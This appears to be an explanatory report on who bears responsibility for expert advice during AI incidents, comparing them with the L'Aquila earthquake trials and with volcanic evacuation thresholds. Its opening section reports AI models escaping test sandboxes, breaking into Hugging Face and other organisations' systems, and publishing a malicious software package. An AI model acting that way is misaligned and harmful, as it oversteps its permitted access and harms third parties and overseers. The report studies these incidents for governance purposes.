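# Who is responsible for expert advice during an AI incident: roles, public messages and legal liability

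## What an AI incident is and who gives advice during one

When an AI system causes harm or may be about to, people have to judge how serious the danger is, decide what to do, and tell those it could affect. Company engineers, outside researchers and public officials share these jobs, and they usually have to start before anyone knows what has gone wrong. Volcanologists, seismologists and weather forecasters have worked under the same pressure for decades, and some have been taken to court over their advice.

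Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sealed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security staff stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing whose model had done it (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI's staff first noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, according to a later OpenAI technical report, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the cause.

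In practice, the victim's security team had to judge the danger during the incident, working from the traces the attack left behind. The company that held the models and test records, and could shut the models off, did not yet know about the danger.

### Incidents, and when one is unfolding

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly over whether potential harm counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that policy bodies mostly require actual harm, while several public databases also include near misses. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights or legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead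 to one of these. The EU's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident", which also mainly requires actual harm. By contrast, *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), advice for practitioners from the non-profit investor In-Q-Tel, includes events that could harm people or property.

How an incident is defined determines who must be told about it. Under the California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or more than a billion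 dollars of damage. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion, which hurt nobody physically, does not seem to fit the first three, and lawyers could argue over the fourth. It would probably count as an incident under the OECD's definition.

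In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or creates a serious chance of it. The definition includes events that have not yet caused harm because advisers are most useful before the harm is complete. An incident is *unfolding* while its cause or extent is unknown and action can still change the outcome.

Brennen warns that finding the cause can take weeks. The guidebook therefore calls for a containment plan, made before any system goes into use, that covers what to do with the system in the meantime. The extent of an incident can remain unknown even after the event itself is over. By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the holes the attacker used, but it still did not know whether customer data was affected, and it urged users to replace their access tokens. A stolen token works until someone cancels it, so replacing tokens could still prevent harm.

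An incident can also end before anyone knows to seek advice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, searched its own test records after OpenAI's announcement. It found that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations, in the earliest case in April. Two of the three had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them in July. An adviser's work therefore starts when someone detects the incident. Sidhu and colleagues list when an incident begins and ends among the field's unsettled questions.

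### Who is involved

Two roles matter more than any job title. An *adviser* is a person or body that estimates the danger for a *decision-maker*, the person or body with the authority to order a protective action. A protective action is a disruptive step to limit harm, such as evacuating a town or switching off a model. One person can hold both roles, as will often happen inside an AI company.

The first people to see trouble are usually the staff of the *developer*, a company that trains and runs advanced AI models (also called a lab). Laws and standards mostly make the firms that build, supply or use a system responsible for monitoring it, according to Sidhu and colleagues. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts also rated developers of general-purpose models as highly responsible for nearly all of 24 risks, with median ratings of 4 or 5 on a five-point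 scale. They rated governance bodies slightly lower. These ratings cover who should reduce the risks in general, though, and a firm that should prevent an accident may not be able to judge it impartially once it has begun.

Outside evaluators are the second group. They include security firms, university researchers and non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, which study whether AI models behave dangerously. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood after the July intrusion. Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mainly test models and give advice. They can also have incidents of their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one that the British institute reported in August, when a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing.

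Regulators enforce the law, and some can order a company to act. Emergency managers coordinate police, hospitals and utilities when harm reaches the public. Their link to AI is new, and California made it explicit by directing developers' reports to the office that also plans for earthquakes and wildfires. The people at risk may be customers, patients, or a company that has never dealt with the developer. They also have decisions to make, even if only whether to change a password, and they can't make them unless someone tells them about the incident.

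There is still little written guidance on how these groups should work together in an emergency. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides from May 2026 for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, separates attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. It lists guidance on responding to such harm as planned work.

### Five steps

The work of handling an incident breaks into five steps, which different people can take and for which different people can be blamed.

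1. **Observe.** Someone collects the signals: alerts, logs, complaints, tremors, gas readings. Automatic monitoring leaves gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.
2. **Estimate the danger.** An adviser turns the signals into a *danger estimate*: how likely a harmful event is in a given period, and how uncertain that figure is. "It will not happen" is a prediction. "Between 1% and 5% this week" is an estimate.
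3. **Decide.** Someone with authority weighs the estimate against the cost of acting. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, asks organisations to settle in advance who may take disruptive steps such as disabling an application.
4. **Tell the public.** Someone explains the danger and what people should do. The great failure here is *false reassurance*, a message that makes a danger seem smaller than the evidence available at the time supports.
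5. **Answer for it afterwards.** Inquiries, courts, journalists and legislators examine what everybody did, with the outcome in front of them.

In real emergencies, the estimate, the decision and the public message overlap, since a decision to switch something off also destroys or produces evidence. It still helps to distinguish them because each can fail on its own. An accurate estimate can lead to a poor decision, and a defensible decision can be announced in a misleading way. After the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, prosecutors charged scientists and officials with involuntary manslaughter, and much of the argument was about who had reassured residents.

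### Hazard and risk

Experts and the public often talk past each other because two words sound alike. A *hazard* is what may happen. The United Nations disaster office, in UNDRR's *Hazard*, defines it as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption, and includes technological hazards such as dam failures and factory explosions. A *risk* is what the hazard would do, and to whom. PreventionWeb's *Hazard* gives the usual shorthand:

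Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Exposure is who and what stands in the way, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. The multiplication signs are a reminder that if any factor is zero, so is the risk: a violent earthquake under an empty desert is a large hazard and almost no risk. (The OECD's "AI hazard" is a narrower thing, an event that has already occurred and could lead to harm.)

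One of Anthropic's incidents fits the formula well. A Claude model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. The hazard was a model that was able and inclined to do this and had an open internet connection. The exposure was every computer that might install the package, and 15 did in about an hour. The vulnerability included a security company's scanner, which ran the package's code and leaked the company's credentials as a result.

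Different people know these three factors. A researcher who has studied the model may be able to say how likely it is to attack something but not know which hospitals run it or whether they have a backup. An expert who is competent to say "this model is unlikely to do that again", a statement about hazard, may, when speaking publicly, go on to say "your patients are safe", which is a statement about risk.

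### The legal words

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that the attack came from another company's test. The news site The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability, or legal responsibility for harm (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

Liability comes in two main forms. Under *criminal liability* the state prosecutes, and a court can fine or imprison. Under *civil liability* an injured party sues, usually for money, and in many countries needs less proof than a prosecutor does. There are also inquests and public inquiries, which aim to establish what happened. *Implications of legal scrutiny processes* (Bretton, Gottsmann and colleagues, 2015) covers six proceedings that followed natural disasters in Italy, Chile, Montserrat, New Zealand and Russia. They included all of these types, along with a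 human rights claim against a state.

Most claims about bad advice are claims of *negligence*, which means harmful carelessness. Suppose an outside evaluator tells a hospital that a faulty AI dosing tool can stay on for another day, and a patient then receives an overdose. The patient's lawyer has three things to show besides the injury:

- The evaluator owed the patient a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming particular people. This is often the hardest part, because the evaluator was advising the hospital and never met the patient.
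- There was a *breach*: the advice fell below the standard of conduct that the duty requires. Being wrong is not enough. The court asks what a competent evaluator would have said on the evidence of that day.
- There was *causation*, the legal link between the breach and the harm. If the hospital would have kept the tool running whatever the evaluator said, the link fails.

The second point assumes that a standard exists. Bretton and colleagues found no commonly recognised standard for how scientists should communicate volcanic hazards to decision-makers. They see this as a legal danger for the scientists, because a court has to work out after the disaster what good practice would have been. AI evaluators, whose field is younger, have even less established practice to cite. Criminal courts can also punish negligence, although in many systems only when it is severe.

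People often confuse two kinds of legal protection. *Immunity* bars a claim or prosecution against a person or body. *Indemnity* is a promise by someone else, usually the state or an employer, to pay an adviser's legal costs and damages. An indemnified adviser can still spend years in court and, if convicted, go to prison.

### How far the comparison with earthquakes and volcanoes holds

After the L'Aquila earthquake, the Italian government asked the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, a panel of geoscientists from several countries, what anyone can know before an earthquake. Much of the commission's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), also applies to AI incidents.

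Large events are rare even when the danger has risen sharply. The commission found that the short-term probability of a large earthquake can climb by orders of magnitude and still stay below 1% a day. If an authority evacuates every time the daily probability rises a hundredfold, from 0.005% to 0.5%, no large earthquake will happen that day in about 199 of every 200 evacuations.

The commission reviewed radon in groundwater, strange animal behaviour, ground strain and other proposed precursors, and found none that reliably signals a large earthquake. Seismologists can identify even a foreshock only after the larger shock has come. Anthropic had a similar problem with warning signs. In its September 2026 review, it attributed the Claude incidents to reckless pursuit of the task and a bias towards treating the real internet as a simulation. It had described milder forms of both in documents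 published with earlier models, but its checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe. Small misbehaviour is common in AI models and seldom leads to a break-in, so the testers could infer little from it at the time.

Precautions are certain to cause considerable disruption, while the harm they guard against is only possible. An evacuation closes a town's businesses. OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls after July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first evidence. Switching off a model that hospitals or banks rely on could itself do harm.

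The comparison fails first over statistics. Earthquakes follow a regular pattern, the Gutenberg–Richter relation:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes above magnitude M in a region, a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. Earthquakes therefore become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, and an active fault system produces roughly 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for each one of magnitude 6. This lets seismologists estimate the rate of large earthquakes by counting small ones. Nobody has shown a comparable law for AI incidents. The counts needed to test one are missing because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, no widely adopted system records near misses. Developers also replace their models within months, so last year's records may describe systems that are no longer in use.

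A second difference is that an AI model produces a written account of its own behaviour, which can be misleading. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, largely because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it withdrew that judgment and said it should not have made such strong claims based on that reasoning.

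The largest difference between an AI incident and a volcanic eruption is the developer's position. The developer holds most of the evidence, including the model, the logs and the test records, and employs many of the people who understand the system best. Outsiders often see only what it agrees to show them. METR's investigation of the Claude incidents, for example, depends on a signed agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks. The developer may be at fault, so an honest estimate of the danger can also be an admission. Scientists at a volcano observatory may be sued over their warnings, but not over the eruption itself, because they did not cause it.

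The developer can also often stop the hazard at its source, which is rarely possible with a volcano. Bretton and colleagues note that there have been very few successful attempts to reduce volcanic hazards themselves, so governments move people out of the way instead. With an AI model, the simplest protective action may be to restrict it or turn it off, as OpenAI did with the research prototype involved in the July intrusion. But OpenAI could not do this until its staff knew that their models were the cause, a week after Hugging Face had dealt with the attack. And if a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people can run their own copies, and no one can switch them all off.

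## L'Aquila: how cautious advice became a reassuring message, and what the courts decided

By the spring of 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, for months, and nobody could say whether a strong one would follow. When deciding each night whether it was safe to sleep indoors, residents relied on what officials and scientists told them. After an earthquake killed 309 people that April, Italian courts spent years deciding who was responsible for what residents had heard.

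### Tremors, a radon forecast and a phone call

The tremors began in October 2008. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) uses more than 1,100 pages of court documents to reconstruct what followed. By March 2009 the tremors were stronger and more frequent, with over 100 that month. Walls cracked, and schools often closed as a precaution. People interviewed for the paper said the city had no civil protection plan.

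L'Aquila had a long history of earthquakes, including one in 1703 that killed more than 3,000 people. According to *The Co-Production of Scientific Advice and Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Scolobig, Mechler and colleagues, 2014), this history led many people to make a habit of going outside and staying there when the ground shook. This habit later became central to the trial.

Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician and amateur seismologist, added to the tension by insisting that a major earthquake was close. He based this on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock. Seismologists rejected his method. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, reported him to the authorities for spreading alarm.

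On the morning of 30 March, the region's civil protection office said in a press release that it foresaw no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon. Bertolaso telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for civil protection, and told her in crude terms that her staff must never say there would be no more earthquakes. He then told her he was arranging a meeting of experts for the next day. Police were tapping the line, and the recording became public during the trial.

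Bertolaso described the meeting as "more of a media move" to "shut up any imbecile" and calm people's worries. He wanted the country's best seismologists to speak in place of officials. He told Stati they would say that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence because they released energy, and so "there will never be the big one". He had just ordered her staff not to make this kind of promise.

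The public and the scientists received a different account of the meeting. In a press note the same day, quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, the department said that the experts would give citizens all the available information on the tremors and that it had raised no alarm. That evening the scientists received a fax asking them to analyse carefully the "scientific and civil protection issues" the tremors raised. Whether they knew of any other purpose remained in dispute throughout the case.

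### One hour on 31 March

The Major Risks Commission is an advisory body that connects the Department of Civil Protection with Italy's scientists. It met, or at least some of its members did, in the regional government's offices from 18:30 to 19:30. Seven of those present later stood trial:

- Franco Barberi, a volcanologist and the commission's deputy president, who took the chair
- Enzo Boschi, president of the national geophysics institute
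- Claudio Eva, a geophysicist
- Gian Michele Calvi, an earthquake engineer
- Giulio Selvaggi, director of the national earthquake centre
- Mauro Dolce, head of the department's own seismic risk office
- Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head

Only Barberi, Boschi, Eva and Calvi were full members of the commission. Twelve other people on the official list, including the mayor and Stati, were in the room.

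Nobody recorded the discussion. A two-page draft of the minutes is dated 2 April, and the formal version is dated 6 April, the day of the earthquake. One attendee told Imperiale and Vanclay that the formal version matched what had happened, and nobody challenged that version at the trial.

According to the minutes, the scientists agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes, that the tremors were unlikely to grow stronger and that they had done little damage so far. The prosecutors later copied several of the scientists' statements into the charge, which Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012), the trial court's written judgment, reproduces in full. One statement was that a shock like that of 1703 was improbable in the short term, although nobody could rule it out completely. Another was that there was no reason to treat a run of small shocks as a sign that a strong one was coming. Barberi added that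 L'Aquila was in an earthquake zone, that a strong earthquake would come sooner or later, and that the only defence was to strengthen buildings and plan better.

This estimate of the danger was in words, without numbers, and it was incomplete. Nobody asked the regional officials what emergency plans they had, and the meeting produced no advice for people sleeping in old stone houses. Dolce recommended that building inspectors pay more attention to chimneys, ceilings and cornices than to load-bearing walls, which the tremors had almost certainly not damaged.

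Stati asked whether she and the mayor should take notice of people spreading alarm. Barberi answered that no instrument could predict an earthquake. Stati then closed the meeting by thanking the scientists for statements that would let her "reassure the public". In Imperiale and Vanclay's reconstruction, nobody objected.

### Where "unlikely" became "no danger"

Stati's thanks depended on a mistake in reasoning. The scientists had dismissed Giuliani's alarm by arguing that nobody can predict an earthquake, and Stati treated that argument as a reason for calm. But if nobody can predict an earthquake, officials could not know that one wasn't coming. Steven Shore, a physicist at the University of Pisa, made this point soon after the trial in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* (2012), writing that telling worried people they have nothing to worry about is both meaningless and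 impossible.

However, the words "no danger" came from an interview that De Bernardinis gave to a local television station a few hours before the meeting. He told the reporter that the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable, because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. He said people would do better to have a glass of Montepulciano d'Abruzzo, a local red wine, than to worry. The station broadcast the interview after the meeting, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

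The experts held a press conference too, with Barberi, De Bernardinis, Stati and the mayor. The speakers repeated that nobody could predict earthquakes, and they suggested no protective measures. But Imperiale and Vanclay found that local and national media carried the interview instead. In it, an official had cited the scientists before they met, and viewers that evening could easily mistake his words for the commission's conclusion.

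The energy argument matched what Bertolaso had told Stati the day before, and it is false. The energy E that an earthquake releases rises steeply with its magnitude M:

log₁₀ E = 1.5M + constant

A magnitude 6.3 earthquake therefore releases about 2,800 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4. Even Bertolaso's hundred tremors of magnitude 4 would release less than 4% of the energy of the magnitude 6.3 earthquake, and nearly all the real tremors were far smaller. Small earthquakes also tend to raise the short-term chance of a large one, although that chance usually stays low. Scolobig and colleagues cite an estimate that 2% of such runs of tremors, called swarms, have been linked to large earthquakes. A 2% chance can fairly be described as "unlikely", but not as "no danger".

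The interview left out the scientists' caveat and suggested that each new tremor was reassuring because it safely released energy. Residents who usually went outside when the ground shook now had a reason to take the shaking as a good sign instead of a warning.

The scientists' own words were open to criticism. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, they held that a run of small tremors makes a major earthquake no more likely. This is a stronger claim than that nobody can tell in advance which runs of tremors will end in a major earthquake, and it is easier to turn into reassurance.

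Late that evening Barberi and Dolce each telephoned Bertolaso. According to the trial documents, both told him that the meeting had gone "as instructed" and that they had pleased Stati by saying that nobody had the tools to forecast earthquakes.

On the night of 5 April two more strong tremors shook the city, at about 23:00 and 1:00. Some people went outside and others stayed in bed. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 on 6 April. Besides those it killed, it injured more than 1,500 people and left tens of thousands homeless.

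### What the prosecutors alleged

The case began in August 2009 with a complaint by a local lawyer, who argued that the impossibility of predicting earthquakes did not excuse the commission and the department from their duty of care. The prosecutors did not accuse the scientists on trial of failing to predict the earthquake, as Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, pointed out in its report on the appeal. Many people still believe that this was the charge, and more than 5,000 scientists signed a letter to Italy's president on that understanding before the verdict.

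Prosecutors charged the seven with negligent manslaughter and negligent injury. They alleged that the defendants had assessed the risk in an "approximate, generic and ineffective" way and then given officials and residents incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. They said this had led 37 people who died and five who were injured to stay indoors.

The charge relied on an article of the penal code about joint negligence, so prosecutors could hold all seven defendants responsible for both De Bernardinis's television remarks and the scientists' statements in the meeting.

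The belief that the scientists were on trial for their science had some basis. The prosecutors' list included the accurate statement that a strong shock was improbable but could not be ruled out. The prosecutors also treated "it is not possible to make predictions" and "any prediction has no scientific foundation" as contradictory, although the two mean the same thing. A seismologist who read the charge had reason to worry that a correct estimate could be used as evidence of a crime.

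The trial opened in September 2011 and took 31 hearings. On 22 October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven defendants and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. On 10 November 2014 the appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended, meaning he would avoid prison unless he offended again. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, confirmed that result on 20 November 2015, and INGV, the national geophysics institute, announced that the ruling had definitively cleared the six.

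### Three rulings and four questions

| | Trial court, 2012 | Appeal court, 2014 | Court of Cassation, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Was the meeting official?** | Yes. It was a proper meeting of the commission, and everyone there knew its public role. | No. The department called it irregularly, too few members came and it was closed to the public. | It was not a regular meeting, but the scientists had to give sound advice either way. |
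| **What standard applied to the estimate?** | A full risk assessment, including weak buildings and the people living in them. | Correct science. No regulation defined a proper risk assessment. | The best available scientific knowledge. |
| **Who owed the public accurate information?** | All seven, who also had to correct misleading statements by the department. | Only the department, and De Bernardinis as its representative. | The civil protection authorities, not their scientific advisers. |
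| **Did the words cause deaths?** | Yes, 29 of the 37 in the charge. | De Bernardinis's words caused 13 deaths. The scientists caused none. | It left the appeal court's findings in place. |

The meeting's status mattered because members of an official commission might have owed duties to the public as well as to the department. Billi looked at what happened in the room, who was there and what the department had announced. The appeal judges looked at how the department had called the meeting. They found no proof that the scientists knew of the press note or any plan to make a public statement, and concluded that the scientists had only been advising the department. The Court of Cassation held that the scientists' task was to advise, whatever the meeting's formal status.

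The judges disagreed most sharply over what the experts' risk estimate had to cover. Billi, in effect, treated risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. L'Aquila was full of weak buildings with people asleep in them, so experts who discussed only the tremors had covered one of the three factors. The appeal judges replied that the department had asked about the tremors, and the Court of Cassation said that everyone at the meeting had known about the buildings for at least 20 years. Imperiale and Vanclay object that this reasoning reduces risk to the chance of an earthquake. It also overlooks that residents might have acted differently if somebody had reminded them how weak their houses were.

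The Court of Cassation relied on a narrower legal point. Italian law required the commission and the department to aim at precaution and prevention but did not specify the steps an adviser must take, so a court could not convict scientists for failing to follow them. Bretton and colleagues had warned that the lack of a recognised standard puts scientists at risk in court. At L'Aquila, the lack of a standard first hurt the defendants, because Billi applied a demanding one of his own, and later helped to acquit them.

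The trial ruling would have required an adviser to monitor what officials later told the public and speak up if it was wrong. Under the higher courts' rulings, an adviser who answers the client's question correctly commits no crime by staying silent while the client misleads people. Romolo Como, who led the prosecution on appeal, told Eos it was "simplistic" to leave all responsibility for communication with De Bernardinis and his department.

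In September 2016 a court acquitted Bertolaso, who had planned the reassurance, and found nothing criminal in the phone call, according to the Italian news agency AGI (2016).

### Did the words kill people?

The earthquake and the collapsing buildings killed the victims, so prosecutors had to prove that each victim had heard the reassurance, believed it, and because of it stayed in a building they would otherwise have left that night.

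Most of the evidence came from relatives and survivors, who described families that had always gone outside after a tremor but stayed in during the week after the meeting. Billi examined each household separately and rejected the link for eight of the dead and for one of the injured, who was working as a night porter in the student residence.

The prosecution also called Antonello Ciccozzi, an anthropologist at the University of L'Aquila. He drew on the theory of social representations, which holds that people make sense of unfamiliar dangers through ideas they share with their community and often take from trusted authorities. He argued that residents abandoned their inherited habit of caution once the country's leading scientists appeared to have declared the tremors harmless. Billi accepted this and described a "double mechanism" in which residents put aside their fear of earthquakes and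 trusted the commission's reassurance because of its authority. He also found that the media had amplified the effect.

There are several weaknesses in this evidence:

- Relatives were recalling ordinary conversations after a catastrophe, and many of them were also claiming damages. Honest people in that position can come to remember one broadcast as decisive.
- The commission was not the only source of reassurance. The region's press release had come out the day before the meeting, and people also talked to neighbours and employers. They had been living with tremors for months and may simply have got used to them.
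- The evidence came from selected households. The 29 deaths for which Billi convicted were under a tenth of the total. The court had no survey of how many residents saw the interview and went outside anyway, or never saw it and stayed in.
- Theories about how communities see danger describe tendencies, and a criminal court needs to know why a particular person stayed in bed, beyond reasonable doubt. Italian judges normally look for a scientific law that connects a cause with its effect, and psychology has none that would predict one person's decision.

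The defence lawyers argued on appeal that nobody had proved a clear link between the meeting and residents' behaviour. Crispi's legal analysis, *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018), describes how the appeal judges replaced the anthropological theory with "maxims of experience", the everyday generalisations on which courts may rely. On that basis they still found that De Bernardinis's words had contributed to 13 deaths, but cleared him of 16 others. Eos explained that the interview made the case against him easier to prove, because a specific, false statement on television, citing scientists, was easier to link to a family's decision than a discussion behind closed doors would have been. The prosecutor at the Court of Cassation nevertheless argued that the commission's message had not undone residents' alarm, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

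### The civil cases

According to Blitz Quotidiano, the new head of civil protection demanded in spring 2015, after the acquittals, that some of the families return the money they had received following the 2012 verdict. They were given 30 days to repay it with interest.

Other families had sued the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the prime minister's office, to which the department belongs. In one case the civil court in L'Aquila ordered the office to pay eight million euros to 30 claimants. According to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*, the judge reasoned that De Bernardinis's statements were capable of influencing residents and that the prime minister's office had a duty to supervise him.

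In 2022, a court rejected a similar claim by the families of seven students who died in the earthquake. The L'Aquila appeal court upheld the decision in July 2024 and ordered the families to pay almost 14,000 euros in legal costs. The judges found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced the students, and blamed the deaths on the students' own "incautious" decision to stay indoors, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*. This is the latest known ruling on the reassurance, though the newspaper expected the families to appeal again.

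Italian civil courts generally ask only whether a causal link is more likely than not, so these claimants had less to prove than the prosecutors did. The results still differed, which suggests that much depends on what each family can show about the evening before the earthquake.

In a 2022 civil case about a collapsed apartment building where 24 people died, a judge cut the compensation by 30% because the victims had stayed inside after the two evening tremors, ANSA (2022) reported. A victim's mother answered that the young people had gone to bed because officials had reassured them, according to VelvetMag (2022). The criminal courts had accepted the same explanation for 13 other victims.

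### Punished for their science, or part of a staged reassurance?

Many seismologists saw the case as an attack on science. Barberi's lawyer told Eos that his client had never understood why he was on trial for a scientific opinion that everyone recognised as correct. Selvaggi told the appeal judges that he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in purple, the highest hazard level, and that he would say the same again. The prosecutors did not accuse the scientists of failing to predict the earthquake, but this defence still counts against the trial verdict, which held scientists responsible for a false statement that one official had recorded before they met.

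Imperiale and Vanclay take the opposing view. They call the meeting a "political stunt" that used the scientists' status to calm the public and cover for the lack of preparation, and they infer that some of the scientists were complicit, naive or both. Billi had gone further in his judgment, describing the defendants' participation in Bertolaso's media operation as "conscious and uncritical".

The wiretap leaves little doubt that Bertolaso intended a performance. The evidence about the scientists is uneven. Barberi spoke at the press conference, and he and Dolce reported to Bertolaso that evening in words that suggest they knew what he wanted. Dolce also worked for the department. Imperiale and Vanclay report no similar evidence about Boschi, Calvi, Eva or Selvaggi. The civil judges in the students' case took a similar view. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per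 gli studenti morti* (2024) quotes their finding that the evidence did not show that the experts, apart from De Bernardinis, had set out to reassure people or play down their own data.

Shore's criticism holds even if there was no plot. The scientists knew what the commission had discussed, so they could have told the public that the reassurance was wrong, but they did not. Five days passed between the broadcast and the earthquake. The criticism is fair to anyone who knew what De Bernardinis had said on television, since a single phone call to a newspaper might have been enough, but it is less fair to someone who went home after the meeting and never saw the interview.

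Lucy Jones, a seismologist who advised the US Geological Survey on reducing risk, told Physics World that the scientists' analysis was technically correct and that she saw nothing criminal in it. But she did not think seismologists should take the acquittals as approval of the way they worked, because they also had to take responsibility for how others communicated their findings.

Scolobig and colleagues emphasise how roles were arranged more than anyone's character. Italian law clearly separated the commission, which advised, from the authorities, which decided and informed the public. But under Bertolaso's plan, the commission's advice went straight to residents. The scientists ended up as advisers, public officials and decision-makers at once, and some may not have known it.

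## Separating the estimate of danger from the decision to act

The usual remedy for the confusion at L'Aquila is to split the work between two parties. Advisers estimate how likely the harm is and say how sure they are, but they don't decide whether to act. An authority that answers to the public weighs that probability against the disruption of acting, gives the order, and takes the blame if it turns out badly.

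Scientists estimate the danger and officials decide whether to act because the two have different knowledge and different mandates. A seismologist has no special knowledge of the value of keeping a town's shops open, and nobody elected her to decide. A mayor can't tell whether a run of tremors has doubled the danger or multiplied it by a hundred. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, add that volcanologists can estimate the probability of an eruption, but an official has to choose between acting and not acting. Somebody therefore has to set the probability at which officials act.

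### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a town lies below a restless volcano. Evacuating it for a week costs an amount C, whether or not the volcano erupts. Evacuating would also prevent some of the loss from an eruption, mainly deaths, and L is the value of that preventable part. (Collapsed houses don't count, because they collapse either way.) Let p be the probability of an eruption that week. Douglas and Azarbakht (2020), in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, lay out the four possible results:

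| | No eruption | Eruption |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 0 | L |
| **Evacuate** | C | C |

A town that evacuates pays C in both columns, so its expected cost is C. A town that stays pays nothing with probability 1 − p and L with probability p, so its expected cost is

(1 − p) × 0 + p × L = pL

Evacuating is cheaper on average when C is less than pL. Dividing both sides by L gives the cost-loss rule:

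act if p > C / L

If evacuating a town costs €1 million and would prevent a loss of €50 million, the threshold for evacuating is a 2% probability of that loss. The expected cost of staying is €500,000 at a probability of 1%, so the town should stay, but it rises to €2.5 million at 5%, so the town should evacuate. The same arithmetic applies to closing a road or switching off an AI model.

The rule minimises average cost, so it treats one disaster that kills 300 people like 300 accidents that kill one person each. An official who thinks the single disaster is worse can put a higher value on L, which lowers the threshold. The version above counts only direct costs and assumes the evacuation works. If half the people refuse to leave, L shrinks and the threshold rises.

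The probability p is a claim about the volcano, and two competent volcanologists with the same data should reach similar estimates. Comparing the cost of an evacuation, C, with the loss it would prevent, L, requires someone to decide how much money is worth spending to save a life, and mayors with identical accounts can reasonably disagree about that.

### A threshold for Vesuvius

Marzocchi and Woo worked out the threshold for Vesuvius, which stands beside Naples. If N people leave and each loses an amount R in income and disruption, the cost is NR. If a proportion E of them would otherwise have died, and the authorities will spend V to save one life, the loss prevented is ENV. N cancels, leaving

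C / L = R / (E × V)

They set R at €8,000, about three months of Italian economic output per person. They set E at 10%, the low end of the range from simulations in which a single pyroclastic flow, a fast current of hot gas and ash, covers 10% to 20% of the area around the volcano.

They inferred V from a relocation scheme that offered families €30,000 to move out of the most dangerous zone. That came to about €8,600 per person, and a long-term resident had roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption. Dividing one by the other gives €860,000 per life saved, which they rounded down to €800,000. The threshold is then

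8,000 / (0.10 × 800,000) = 0.10

so the authorities should evacuate once the probability of an eruption passes 10%. Near that threshold, about nine evacuations in ten would turn out to be unnecessary.

The threshold could easily halve to 5%, either because E is 20% or because V doubles. V is a political choice, but E is a scientific estimate, so the decision-maker does not set the loss alone. Advisers have to estimate how many people an evacuation would save as well as how likely the eruption is. The €800,000 figure is only inferred from a housing offer. Marzocchi and Woo expected that the civil protection authorities might have to revise many of the inputs substantially.

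The calculation also shows why scientists shouldn't set the threshold themselves. In simulated eruptions near Naples and Auckland, some volcanologists waited for a reasonably high probability before calling for an evacuation. Marzocchi and Woo explain this by the scientists' own interests, since no expert wants to be responsible for evacuating a city unnecessarily. A 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow looks like weak evidence to a researcher, but people living in its path may find it intolerable. In 1999, the volcanologists at Tungurahua in Ecuador instead gave an early alert that led to a temporary evacuation, and they lost some credibility.

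### Was it worth evacuating L'Aquila?

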